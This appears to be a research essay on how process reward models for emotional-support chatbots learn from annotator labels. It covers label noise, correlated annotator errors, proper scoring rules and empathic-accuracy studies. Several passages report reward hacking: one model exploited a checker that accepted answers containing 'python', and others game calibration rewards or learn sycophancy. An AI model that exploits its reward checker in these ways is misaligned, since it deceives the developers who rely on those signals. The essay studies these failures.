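Funder's approach assumes that there is a fact for the judges to get right, but this is disputed for emotions. Charles Darwin published his book on emotional expression in 1872, and *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) notes that scientists still disagree about the subject.

On the basic-emotion view, which *When You're Smiling* traces to Darwin, emotions such as anger, fear and happiness are distinct states, each with a typical facial expression. When a face does not match the emotion, supporters of this view explain the mismatch by social rules about what people may show, or by deliberate suppression. A seeker who smiles politely would then have a definite emotion behind the smile, and a label for that emotion would be right or wrong even if no observer knew which.

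Lisa Feldman Barrett and other constructionists argue that the brain makes each emotion from bodily sensations, the situation and the concepts a person has learned. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they found that expressions vary greatly with culture, situation and person, and that similar facial movements can go with different emotions.

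In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific facial movements. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. But the photographs show how the actors portrayed emotions, not what they felt. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) warn against confusing how accurately observers read a person's emotion with how they respond to the person's appearance. Annotators who label a polite message as happy may be describing only how the message appears.

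A much larger experiment found a closer link between face and feeling. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial responses were very good predictors of the average experience people reported for each video, and facial movements largely had the same meaning across cultures. But individuals varied widely. A step label is about one person, so even an excellent prediction of how people feel on average can be wrong about that person.

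Appraisal theorists instead think that parts of an expression come directly from how someone evaluates a situation, and that observers infer these evaluations before they name an emotion (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*). A support model could also separate evaluations from emotions in its reasoning. A grader can find at least some support in the transcript for "She thinks the games are worth trying", because she wrote that she would try them. The further inference, "She is happy", is much less secure.

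The theories have different implications for labels even in a text chat, where no faces are visible. On the basic-emotion view, the seeker either is or is not in the state that "happy" names. On the constructionist view, her experience is equally real, but whether it counts as relief or happiness depends partly on the concepts she applies to it. There may be no settled answer until someone asks her, and asking may help to settle it. "Fury" would still be wrong, since nothing in her experience resembles it. A developer who takes the constructionist view would have reason to accept several closely related labels and to prefer the seeker's own word where she gives one. Annotators share her language and many of her concepts, but they cannot tell from this which concept fits what she felt that evening.

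### The reading that the evidence supports best

Under the criterion of evidential support, an annotator's statement that the seeker is happy is correct if it is the best-justified reading of the chat, even if the seeker is not happy.

This kind of correctness differs from the kind in arithmetic. If the baker has 24 rolls and sells 10, it follows deductively that 14 remain, and nothing else we learn about her day could change that as long as both premises are true. A reader of the chat has to make an inference to the best explanation, which means choosing the explanation that best accounts for what she observes. Happiness explains the warm thanks and the promise to try the games, but lingering loneliness explains them almost as well, so the reader's inference can be sound and its conclusion still false.

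Some invented numbers show how often that could happen. Of 100 seekers in this situation, suppose that 40 end the chat happy, 40 relieved but lonely, and 20 disappointed but polite. Suppose also that 60% of the happy ones, 30% of the lonely ones and 50% of the polite ones write "Thank you so much, I'll try that". The message then comes from 24 happy, 12 lonely and 10 polite seekers, 46 in all. The probability that its writer is happy is

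$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.24}{0.46} \approx 0.52$$

"Happy" is at least twice as likely as either alternative, so it is the best-supported reading for all 46 seekers, but it is false for 22 of them. More careful reasoning from the same message would not reduce that number, though more information might.

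Graders can apply evidential support as a criterion from the transcript alone, without a self-report, and they need not penalize a model for missing something it had no way of knowing. But the proportions it relies on are hard to establish. Hodges and colleagues describe how people infer thoughts and feelings by combining the cues in front of them with what they know about people in general, about similar people and about this person. Annotators with different experience can therefore reason equally well and reach different conclusions. Checking their background assumptions, such as whether 40 of 100 such seekers really are happy, would require self-reports from many seekers.

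A single True/False label cannot record both whether a step is well supported and whether it is true. The table below shows the four possible combinations for two lines of reasoning.

| Reasoning | The seeker is happy | The seeker is relieved but lonely |
|---|---|---|
| "She thanks me warmly and plans to try the games, so she is happy." | Well supported and true | Well supported but false |
| "People who talk to chatbots are always lonely, so she is lonely." | Badly supported and false | Badly supported but true |

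If True means "well supported", both cells in the upper row get the same label, and the data no longer record the model's mistake about the lonely seeker. If True means "matches what she feels", a prejudice that happens to be right gets the same label as a careful inference. If True requires both, False covers three different situations. Graders in mathematics meet a milder version of this problem when a step follows correctly from an earlier mistake, as in the baker's "15 rolls fill 7 bags". They can settle it with a convention because they can check both the deduction and the premise, whereas graders of the chat can check only whether a step is well supported.

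A developer could have a reader label whether the transcript supports a statement and have the seeker label whether the statement is true. The developer could also have the model state a probability, such as a 52% chance that the seeker is happy, and compare many such statements with self-reports. Merely adding "may" would not help, because "The seeker may feel happy" is hard to prove wrong with any evidence and gives the model little guidance for its reply.

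### The reading that helps

By the usefulness criterion, a step is correct if acting on it helps the target. Reading the lonely seeker as happy leads to a friendly goodbye when she needed more conversation, so the line is False. This criterion suits a support chatbot, whose purpose is to help. It also avoids disputes that make no practical difference, since no one has to choose between "happy" and "relieved" if both would lead to the same reply.

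But the most useful reading may be an unlikely one. Suppose that saying goodbye to a lonely seeker does five units of harm, and asking anyone else an unnecessary question does one. In the invented example, 12 of the 46 people who send the message are lonely, or 26%. The expected harm is 0.26 × 5 = 1.30 for saying goodbye and 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 for asking another question. The chatbot should therefore ask, even though the seeker is twice as likely to be happy as lonely. Marking "lonely" as correct for that reason would treat a precaution as a claim about how she feels. The model could instead write that she is probably happy but that it is worth making sure.

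An accurate reading of someone's feelings can also do harm. Hodges and colleagues argue that people can use an accurate understanding of others for kind, neutral or malicious purposes. A salesperson who correctly senses that a customer is lonely may use that to sell her a subscription. If we labeled statements by their usefulness, the same true statement about her loneliness would be correct in a support chat and incorrect in the sales call.

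The result also depends on the reply, so an accurate reading may not help the seeker if the reply is clumsy. A kind reply can also make up for a mistaken reading, just as the baker's false step still led to the right number of bags. Someone must also judge whether the seeker was helped, and over what period, since a conversation that cheers her up tonight may do nothing for the rest of the holidays. She could report on this herself, with the weaknesses of any self-report, or a developer could use a simulated user, a language model that plays her part.

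Developers who have only transcripts can apply consensus and evidential support, and in this example both criteria approve the false reading.

| Criterion | Who can apply it | What it measures | Where it fails | Label for "happy" when the seeker is lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The seeker, if someone asks her | What she believes and is willing to say about her feeling | Poor introspection, faded memory, unclear scales, concealment | False |
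| Consensus of observers | Several annotators or judging models | How far observers interpret the chat alike | Shared stereotypes, information missing from the transcript | True |
| Evidential support | A careful reader of the transcript | How well the reading is justified | Sound inferences with false conclusions, untested assumptions about what is typical | True |
| Usefulness | Whoever can observe what happens to the seeker after the reply | The effect of acting on the reading | Helpful but false readings, true readings put to bad use, effects of the reply itself | False |

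## What a reward model learns from observers' labels

A developer who has only transcripts must get step labels from observers. A PRM trained on those labels learns to predict what an annotator would say, not what the target feels, as a short derivation shows.

### The probability that an annotator says True

Let *x* be the text of a chat and *s* an emotion-inference step about it, such as "The seeker feels relieved". Let *p* be the probability that *s* is true of the target, judged by her private self-report. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator marks *s* True. Both probabilities depend on *x* and *s*.

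Suppose many annotators label this step or, as is more usual, many steps very much like it. A share *q* of the labels are True and the rest are False. If the PRM outputs the number *r*, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(r) = -q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r)$$

and the slope of that loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dr} = -\frac{q}{r}+\frac{1-q}{1-r} = \frac{r-q}{r(1-r)}$$

The slope is negative when *r* is below *q* and positive when *r* is above *q*, so the loss is lowest at *r* = *q*. This calculation does not involve the probability *p*. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, training brings the output to *q*.

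The two probabilities are related through the annotators' mistakes. Let *u* be the chance that an annotator rejects the step when it is true, and *v* the chance that an annotator accepts it when it is false. Then, as Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show,

$$q = (1-u)\,p+v\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that 100 targets close a chat with warm thanks. In private, 70 report relief and 30 report continued distress. Their texts look alike, and 95% of annotators mark "relieved" True for targets in both groups. So *p* is 0.70, *u* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.95, which gives *q* = 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.95. The PRM learns 0.95. If it started at the correct figure of 0.70, its average loss would be 0.40, compared with 0.20 at 0.95, so training would move it away from the correct figure.

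Majority voting widens the gap. If three annotators read each text independently, the majority label is True 99.3% of the time, and with five it is True 99.9% of the time. A PRM trained on majority labels therefore learns to predict a number close to 1. With more annotators, the average label settles closer to 0.95 and the majority label approaches 1, but neither moves toward 0.70.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.95 does no harm if the PRM only has to pick the likelier of "relieved" and "distressed", because "relieved" wins at either value. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) makes the general point that a PRM's scores can rank options correctly and still be wrong as probabilities, and it reports that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of success. But the ranking here is correct only as long as most of these targets are relieved. If 40 of the 100 reported relief instead of 70, and their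 texts stayed the same, annotators would give the same labels. The PRM would still learn 0.95 and rank "relieved" higher, although that would be false for 60 people.

### Errors that more annotators can and cannot remove

The usual defence of noisy labels is that errors cancel out over many annotators. That is true of some errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split an annotator's tendency to give a certain label into four parts:

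$$Y = \mu+\beta+\rho+\sigma$$

Here *μ* is the truth about the item, and *β* is an error the item causes in every reader. *ρ* is the effect of an annotator's lasting habits, such as taking all thanks for mere politeness, and *σ* is the effect of passing influences such as tiredness. Averaging over many annotators removes *σ*. It removes *ρ* only if the annotators' habits bias their labels in different directions, and it never removes *β*, which includes errors caused by what a transcript leaves out.

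In the example, each annotator misjudges an average of 32 of the 100 targets, including 5% of the 70 who are relieved and 95% of the 30 who are not. The table compares this with a hypothetical case in which annotators are also wrong 32% of the time but make their mistakes independently of one another.

| Annotators per text | Wrong majority labels per 100, unrelated errors | Wrong majority labels per 100, shared errors |
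|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 19 | 30 |
| 25 | 3 | 30 |

The 30 that remain are the distressed targets. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers such cases. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls and levels off at the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If common influences never make the voters that unreliable, the majority still reaches the truth, but more slowly.

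The annotators need not talk to each other for this to happen. Each can work alone and conscientiously, and their errors will still coincide because they read the same words. The correlation between two annotators' errors in the example is 0.78. *Odds Law* gives the number of independent voters that *n* correlated ones are worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

where *γ* is the correlation. Three annotators are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number about 1.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of an average vote, which stops shrinking at a level set by the correlation.

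Models used as judges in place of annotators also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), even a unanimous verdict from ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

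Correlation and bias are separate problems, so fixing the correlation would not remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical annotators under emotional strain. If strain affects 20% of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply, the average preference shifts by 3 points. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels estimate the average only as precisely as those of about 48 independent annotators. But the 3-point shift is the same at any correlation, including zero.

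A reward model can also turn a habit that annotators share into a rule that it applies to new texts. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if annotators tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in itself, even from data that cover both sides of an issue. Similarly, if observers tend to label thanks as relief, a reward model could learn that thanks means relief.

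Chew and colleagues looked for the four parts in real labels, using 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Errors varied more between texts than between annotators or sessions, and the odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous texts. Because the researchers had to define an error as a departure from the annotators' consensus, the study could not detect mistakes that all four made, which are the kind that matter most for emotion-inference steps.

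### Agreement sets a ceiling on validity

Psychologists have a formula for how much agreement can reveal about validity. In classical test theory, as Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, set it out, a score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*, which equals the squared correlation between *X* and *T*. Let *Y* be the criterion, here the target's self-report. If the random error is unrelated to *Y*, then

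$$\text{corr}(X,Y) = \text{corr}(T,Y)\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Labels with a reliability of 0.25 therefore cannot correlate above 0.5 with self-reports, so low agreement among observers rules out high validity.

High agreement between annotators makes high validity possible but doesn't guarantee it. The name "true score" is misleading, because *T* is only the average result of repeating the same measurement in the same way. For annotators' labels, *T* is what annotators would say on average, not what the target feels. The correlation between the two, corr(*T*, *Y*), can't be determined from how much annotators agree.

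The actual validity can be well below the ceiling. For example, we can add to the 100 grateful targets another 100 whose last message is plainly despairing. None of the added targets reports relief, and only 5% of annotators mark "relieved" True for them. Any two annotators then agree on 90.5% of the labels, and kappa is 0.81. Because the annotators use True equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels and so serves as the reliability. The ceiling is therefore √0.81, or 0.90, but the actual correlation between one annotator's labels and the targets' reports is 0.66. It would be 0.45 if only 40 of the grateful targets had reported relief, and 0 if relief had been equally common in both groups. Kappa is 0.81 in all three cases because it is calculated only from the annotators' labels.

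Percentage agreement has a similar limit. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the average accuracy of a large group of annotators cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, as long as one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. An agreement of 90.5% therefore allows an accuracy of up to 95%, but the annotators' accuracy for the grateful targets is 68%.

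Smits and colleagues found high reliability but modest validity in a depression questionnaire that 242 patients filled in. Its reliability was 0.93, which put the ceiling on its validity at 0.96, but its correlation with a clinical diagnosis was 0.40. Some of the shortfall may arise because the diagnosis was yes or no, which a graded score cannot match perfectly. Random error in self-reports of emotion also lowers the correlation that researchers can measure.

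The same article warns against building a questionnaire by keeping only the questions that correlate best with one another, since this raises reliability but tends to lower the correlation with an outside criterion. Dropping annotators who often disagree with the others, as Uesato and colleagues did in mathematics, could have a similar effect. In the example of the 100 grateful targets, if the annotators who doubt that thanks means relief were dropped, the PRM would learn 1 instead of 0.95.

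### Correcting for label noise

Machine learning research gives good reasons to worry less about wrong labels than this argument suggests. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that a model can learn the right classification from wrong labels if the chance of an error depends on the true class but not on the input. The proof assumes that each label is flipped independently and that the flip rates for the two classes add up to less than 1. The method changes the loss so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss over the correct ones. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy stayed above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

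For a PRM, the correction amounts to solving the earlier equation for *p*:

$$p = \frac{q-v}{1-u-v}$$

Suppose annotators reject 10% of true steps and accept 20% of false ones, whatever the text. If 70% of the steps are true, the annotators mark 69% of them True. The formula recovers the correct share, (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.70. This corrects for careless annotators, and even for annotators who are generally too lenient.

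The formula fails for the grateful targets because *u* and *v* add up to 1, so it divides by zero. Annotators mark "relieved" True equally often for the relieved and distressed targets in this group, so their labels don't help distinguish them. Using average error rates for the whole dataset avoids the division by zero but makes the estimate worse. Over all 200 targets, *u* is 0.05 and *v* is about 0.26, which gives a corrected probability of 1.00 for the grateful targets. This is further from 0.70 than the uncorrected 0.95.

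The errors are a problem because they depend on the text. Such errors are normal in practice, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that ambiguous inputs naturally get more wrong labels. Im and Grigas studied noise that depends on both the input and the true class, and proved that learning a reliable model from noisy labels requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. For emotion-inference steps, clean labels would have to come from targets. The grateful targets fall just outside this theory, which assumes that the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every input.

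In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concluded that in reinforcement learning, also, the structure of an error matters more than its rate. When errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor 1 − *u* − *v*, the same quantity that Natarajan and colleagues divide by, and learning stops when it reaches zero. Above zero, models can tolerate many errors. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without any reversals. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A support model could exploit a similar error if it earned a reward whenever it interpreted thanks as relief.

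### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Majority voting discards the labels of the 5% of annotators who marked "relieved" False. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes keeping such differences by training a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. It is simpler to train on a soft label, here the share of annotators who chose True. Either method stops the PRM's output from rising from 0.95 to 1. Soft labels also distinguish the grateful messages from a message that split annotators evenly, so a developer can see where observers are unsure.

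However, the annotators' answers vary less than the targets' feelings. Nearly all the annotators assume that someone who says thanks is no longer distressed, but three in ten of the people who wrote the messages still are. Soft labels preserve the annotators' 0.95 without bringing it any closer to the true 0.70.

Preserving disagreement is most justified in tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive. Chew and colleagues describe these as tasks where each annotator may have their own truth, since two people can apply different but consistent standards. That reasoning does not apply to the target's relief. If anyone has an individual truth about it, it is the target, who is not one of the annotators. An annotator's outlook can affect how he reads her message but not how she feels.

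A more cautious approach is to treat agreement as ambiguous. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method which considers, when annotators or models agree, both that the label may be correct and that they may share a bias. It updates the probability of each explanation as new judgements come in and uses the result to decide whether to collect more. But if everyone on the panel reads the same transcript with the same assumption, further judgements fit both explanations equally well, and only evidence from outside the transcript could distinguish them.

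### Scoring stated probabilities

A scoring rule gives a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call such a rule proper if, on average, the best score goes to whoever states the true probability. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Let the outcome be 1 if the target reports relief and 0 if not. A model that says 0.7 for each of the 100 grateful targets has an average score of

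$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2+0.3\times(0-0.7)^2 = 0.063+0.147 = 0.21$$

A model that outputs 1 gets a penalty of 0 for each of the 70 relieved targets and 1 for each of the others, an average of 0.30. Outputting 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.27. In general, the average penalty is 0.21 plus the squared difference between the output and 0.7, so it is lowest when the output is 0.7.

When annotators' labels are the outcome, the same rule favours 0.95 over 0.70, with average penalties of 0.05 and 0.11 respectively. A proper rule rewards a model for reporting the true probability of whatever outcome the developer scores. Cross-entropy is also a proper rule, as Damani and colleagues note, so the PRM's 0.95 accurately predicts what annotators say. To get 0.70, the developer has to change the labels rather than the loss.

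That doesn't have to take many reports. A developer could use reports from 100 randomly chosen targets who wrote such messages to estimate the share who are relieved to within about 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A million annotators' labels would only estimate the 0.95 more precisely. The reports would still have the weaknesses of any self-report, and people who agree to give one may differ from those who don't.

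Damani and colleagues train language models to state an answer and their confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model therefore earns more by giving a likely answer with calibrated confidence than by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. If 70% of grateful targets are relieved, "relieved" with confidence 0.7 earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while "furious" with confidence 0 earns 0. This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. If only half the targets were relieved and the penalty were the cross-entropy loss, "relieved" with confidence 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for "furious".

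In an experiment with questions about short texts, some with the relevant paragraphs removed, ordinary training on correctness left a gap of 0.37 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The combined reward reduced the gap to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%). However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models can game some rewards that combine correctness and confidence.

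Scoring probabilities against targets' reports solves false certainty but does not reveal which 30 of the 100 are distressed. The loss of 0.21 is the lowest anyone can achieve from these texts.

### Three predictions

The argument so far is mathematical and uses invented numbers, but it implies three things about real PRMs that learn from observers' labels. Researchers could test each of them on a set of chats that have both fresh annotations and private reports from the targets.

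**Such a PRM should match the typical observer.** Its scores should be closer to the share of new annotators who mark a step True than to the share of targets who confirm it. The prediction is wrong if the scores are at least as close to the targets' share. Outperforming a single annotator would not refute it, because a model can average out individual mistakes, as the panel did when it reduced the errors from 32 to 30.

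One serious objection to the prediction is that a reward model may not reproduce the labels it was trained on. In mathematics, Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model agreed better with correct step labels than with its own training labels. A language model has also been trained on many first-person accounts of people who said thank you and felt miserable, and a PRM built on it might keep some of that knowledge after a short training run. The derivation applies to training with plentiful labels, so the PRM should match observers more closely as the number of labels grows. If language models supply the labels, the PRM might learn to imitate an especially uniform observer, since *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did.

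**A PRM trained on observers' labels should fail most where targets feel something atypical or conceal what they feel.** In the example, its errors fall almost entirely on the distressed targets. But any reader of the same texts would do worst with unusual people, including a model that had learned the correct 0.70. A fair test would therefore compare this PRM with one trained on targets' reports about similar chats. For the distressed targets, the first PRM's output of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.90, which is worse than the 0.49 for an output of 0.70. For the relieved targets, the first PRM does better, scoring almost 0 against 0.09. Real PRMs trained on observers' labels should likewise do slightly better on typical targets and much worse on the rest. Researchers could identify concealment by asking targets in confidence whether their messages showed how they felt.

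**The PRM will probably favour confident, conventional readings when developers use it as a reward.** Suppose a support model initially reads 70% of the grateful targets as relieved and 30% as distressed, and the PRM gives these readings 0.95 and 0.05. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(*Δ*/*λ*), where *Δ* is the difference in reward and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* at 0.2, the trained model would output "relieved" 99.5% of the time.

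The figure would still rise to 94.5% with the correct rewards of 0.70 and 0.30, because rewarding single answers favours the most probable one, so observers' labels would be only part of the cause. *SanSi* (2026) explains that when a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on one option. A test should therefore train one support model with each kind of PRM and compare how often they mention mixed or unexpected feelings. The result may also depend on how annotators label hedged steps. If they usually mark steps like "She may still be distressed" as True, the support model could learn to be vague instead of conventional.

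## Laboratory studies of how well people read each other

Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have studied how accurately people read each other. In two study designs introduced in the early 1990s, researchers score observers' judgments against the target's own account. The observers judge particular moments, not the person's general mood. This makes the designs the closest human counterpart to step labels, since an emotion-inference step also states what someone feels at one point in a conversation.

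### Stopping the tape

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues published the first design in 1990. They film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they distinctly remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each watches the recording paused at the other's stopping points and writes a guess at what the other was thinking or feeling. In another version, strangers do the guessing, so that many observers can judge the same person.

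Judges then compare each guess with what the target wrote. They give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. The observer's score is the percentage of possible points earned. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) includes an example from students arguing about which films had been most influential. One target had written "BORED!" An observer who guessed that this person felt uninterested, bored and uncomfortable earned 2 points. The guess "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned 1, and a guess that the person was fairly interested earned 0.

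Scores are usually low. In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20%, close friends about 30%, and married couples the same as friends or slightly higher. He had seen hardly anyone score above 60%. These are round figures summarizing years of experiments, but later work has produced similar ones.

*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the larger experiments. In a laboratory furnished as a living room, 155 couples discussed a source of conflict for 11 minutes. The partners then watched the recording separately. It paused every 90 seconds, and each person typed their own thoughts and feelings from the preceding ten seconds, then guessed their partner's. Four judges scored each guess.

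| Who guessed | What they guessed | Average score | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Partner's thoughts | 20.3% | 0% and 55% |
| Men | Partner's feelings | 21.3% | 0% and 68% |
| Women | Partner's thoughts | 19.3% | 0% and 48% |
| Women | Partner's feelings | 21.6% | 0% and 52% |

These couples had been together for an average of 12 years, yet they did no better than Ickes's strangers. The fixed pauses may be one reason, because they made people report a thought and a feeling even when they had nothing distinct in mind. The topic may be another, since Hodges and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read their romantic partners less accurately when the conversation threatened the relationship, perhaps because they saw what they wanted to see.

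An observer can score 20% with exact matches on 20% of the guesses and misses on the rest, or with partial matches on 40% and no exact ones. If each guess were labeled True or False instead, the share marked True could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on the mix and on whether a partial match counts as True.

An annotator who labels reasoning steps only has to accept or reject a feeling already stated in the model's reasoning, which is easier than coming up with "bored" unaided, as Ickes's observers had to. But the annotator usually has only a transcript, while most of Ickes's observers could see and hear the target.

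### Following a feeling as it changes

In the other main design, which Levenson and Ruef introduced in 1992, people rate feelings continuously. In *It Takes Two* (2008), Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner used a version that many later researchers have adopted. They filmed 14 people talking about the most positive and most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. These targets then watched their own recordings and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt at each moment while speaking. Later, 33 observers each watched 20 of the clips and used the same slider to rate how the target was feeling.

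The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over five-second periods, removed the part of each rating that carried over from the previous one, and then calculated the correlation between the two sets for each observer and clip. Without the removal step, two sets of ratings that both drifted downwards during a sad story would correlate strongly even if they disagreed about every smaller change. The average correlation was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Individual results ranged from 0.99 to −0.82, so some observers tended to move the slider down where the target had moved it up.

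Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, obtained a higher average of 0.62, with a range of 0.21 to 0.92, from 59 students who watched 16 short videos. They list averages of 0.46 to 0.68 from earlier experiments. However, they report no correction for carry-over, and they left out events that had caused only weak feelings in the target and targets who showed little emotion. The 0.62 therefore applies to expressive speakers telling emotional stories, and the figure for ordinary conversation is probably lower.

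The slider runs only from negative to positive. Someone who feels relieved but still anxious might set it at 5, and so might someone who feels nothing much. An observer who also chooses 5 has matched the target's rating but may not know which of these the target felt. Ickes's method can distinguish them because the target and the observer both write down what the target felt. Hodges and colleagues know of one study in which a researcher gave the same observers both kinds of test, and the two scores were uncorrelated, so the 20% and the 0.62 do not measure the same skill.

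Rum and Perry describe a third design, which researchers use mostly with romantic partners. Both partners keep a diary, noting each day how they feel and how they think the other feels. This brings the research closer to everyday life, but it ties each inference to a day instead of a moment in a conversation.

### Some people are easier to read than others

Zaki and colleagues examined why accuracy varied so much between pairs of observers and targets. Before filming, the targets completed a questionnaire about how visible their emotions usually are to other people. Observers were more accurate about targets who described themselves as expressive (a correlation of 0.21). Observers' own reports of how strongly they share other people's emotions had almost no relationship with their accuracy (0.04). However, observers who reported sharing emotions strongly were more accurate than other observers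 when the target was very expressive, but not when the target was very inexpressive.

Expressive targets did not report stronger feelings than the others, so observers were not simply responding to more intense emotion. The average correlation for the least expressive quarter of targets was still 0.34, and observers could tell these targets' positive stories from their negative ones. Strangers can pick up some information about a target's feelings even when the target shows little, but how much they pick up depends heavily on the target.

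Vilas and colleagues found an even stronger effect of expressiveness for positive stories, where it accounted for 78% of the differences in accuracy between videos. But there were only eight positive videos, and expressiveness made no significant difference for the eight negative ones.

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Lin, Simon and Gutsell (2024), in *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy*, brought 27 pairs of strangers face to face. Each person told their partner one positive and one negative story, each about two minutes long, while the partner stayed silent but was free to smile or frown. Research assistants counted both people's facial expressions. Listeners who showed more expressions were more accurate about the speaker's feelings (a correlation of 0.38), but the speaker's expressions were not significantly correlated with the listener's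 accuracy (0.12).

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. With only 54 people, the correlation of 0.12 that Lin and colleagues found is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.37, and the 0.21 that Zaki and colleagues found is well inside that range. Lin and colleagues had calculated that they needed 45 pairs. They also counted facial expressions during a single conversation, whereas Zaki and colleagues asked people how expressive they generally are. Lin's speakers wore caps for recording brain activity and talked to someone they had just met, and both may have made them more guarded than usual.

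The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because a high score can mean either that the listener followed the speaker closely or that neither of them changed their rating much. Lin and colleagues compared the two people's ratings second by second and counted a match whenever both went up, both went down or both stayed the same. Suppose a speaker changes her rating six times in 120 seconds. A listener who never changes his rating matches her in 114 of those seconds and scores 0.95. A listener who notices every change but always reacts one second late is wrong twice for each change and scores 0.90.

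Lin and colleagues suggest that listeners may mimic the speaker's face and come to share some of the feeling. Alternatively, attentive listeners may both react more and judge better. The researchers accounted for how much the listeners liked their partners, but not how closely they paid attention. If mimicry is the explanation, people who label transcripts lose that source of accuracy because they have no face to mimic.

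The accuracy of emotion labels also depends on how expressive the target is. If a person shows little of what she feels, a more sensitive annotator will not help much. The labels will be least accurate for the least expressive people, and those people cannot be identified from the labels alone.

### How much comes from words

In experiments, words are the most useful source of information about other people's thoughts and feelings. Many people, though, think of reading others as a matter of faces and gestures. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked 19 adults what nonverbal cues express, ten said feelings more than thoughts, nine said both equally, and none said thoughts more than feelings.

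Gesn and Ickes showed in 1999 that observers who only heard a recording did about as well as those who also saw it. Observers who saw the picture but heard a soundtrack with the words made unintelligible did much worse. Hall and Schmid Mast extended this experiment with 197 students, including some who watched the video without sound and others who read only a transcript. Those who read the transcript did better than those who watched the silent video but worse than those who could hear the voices. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues.

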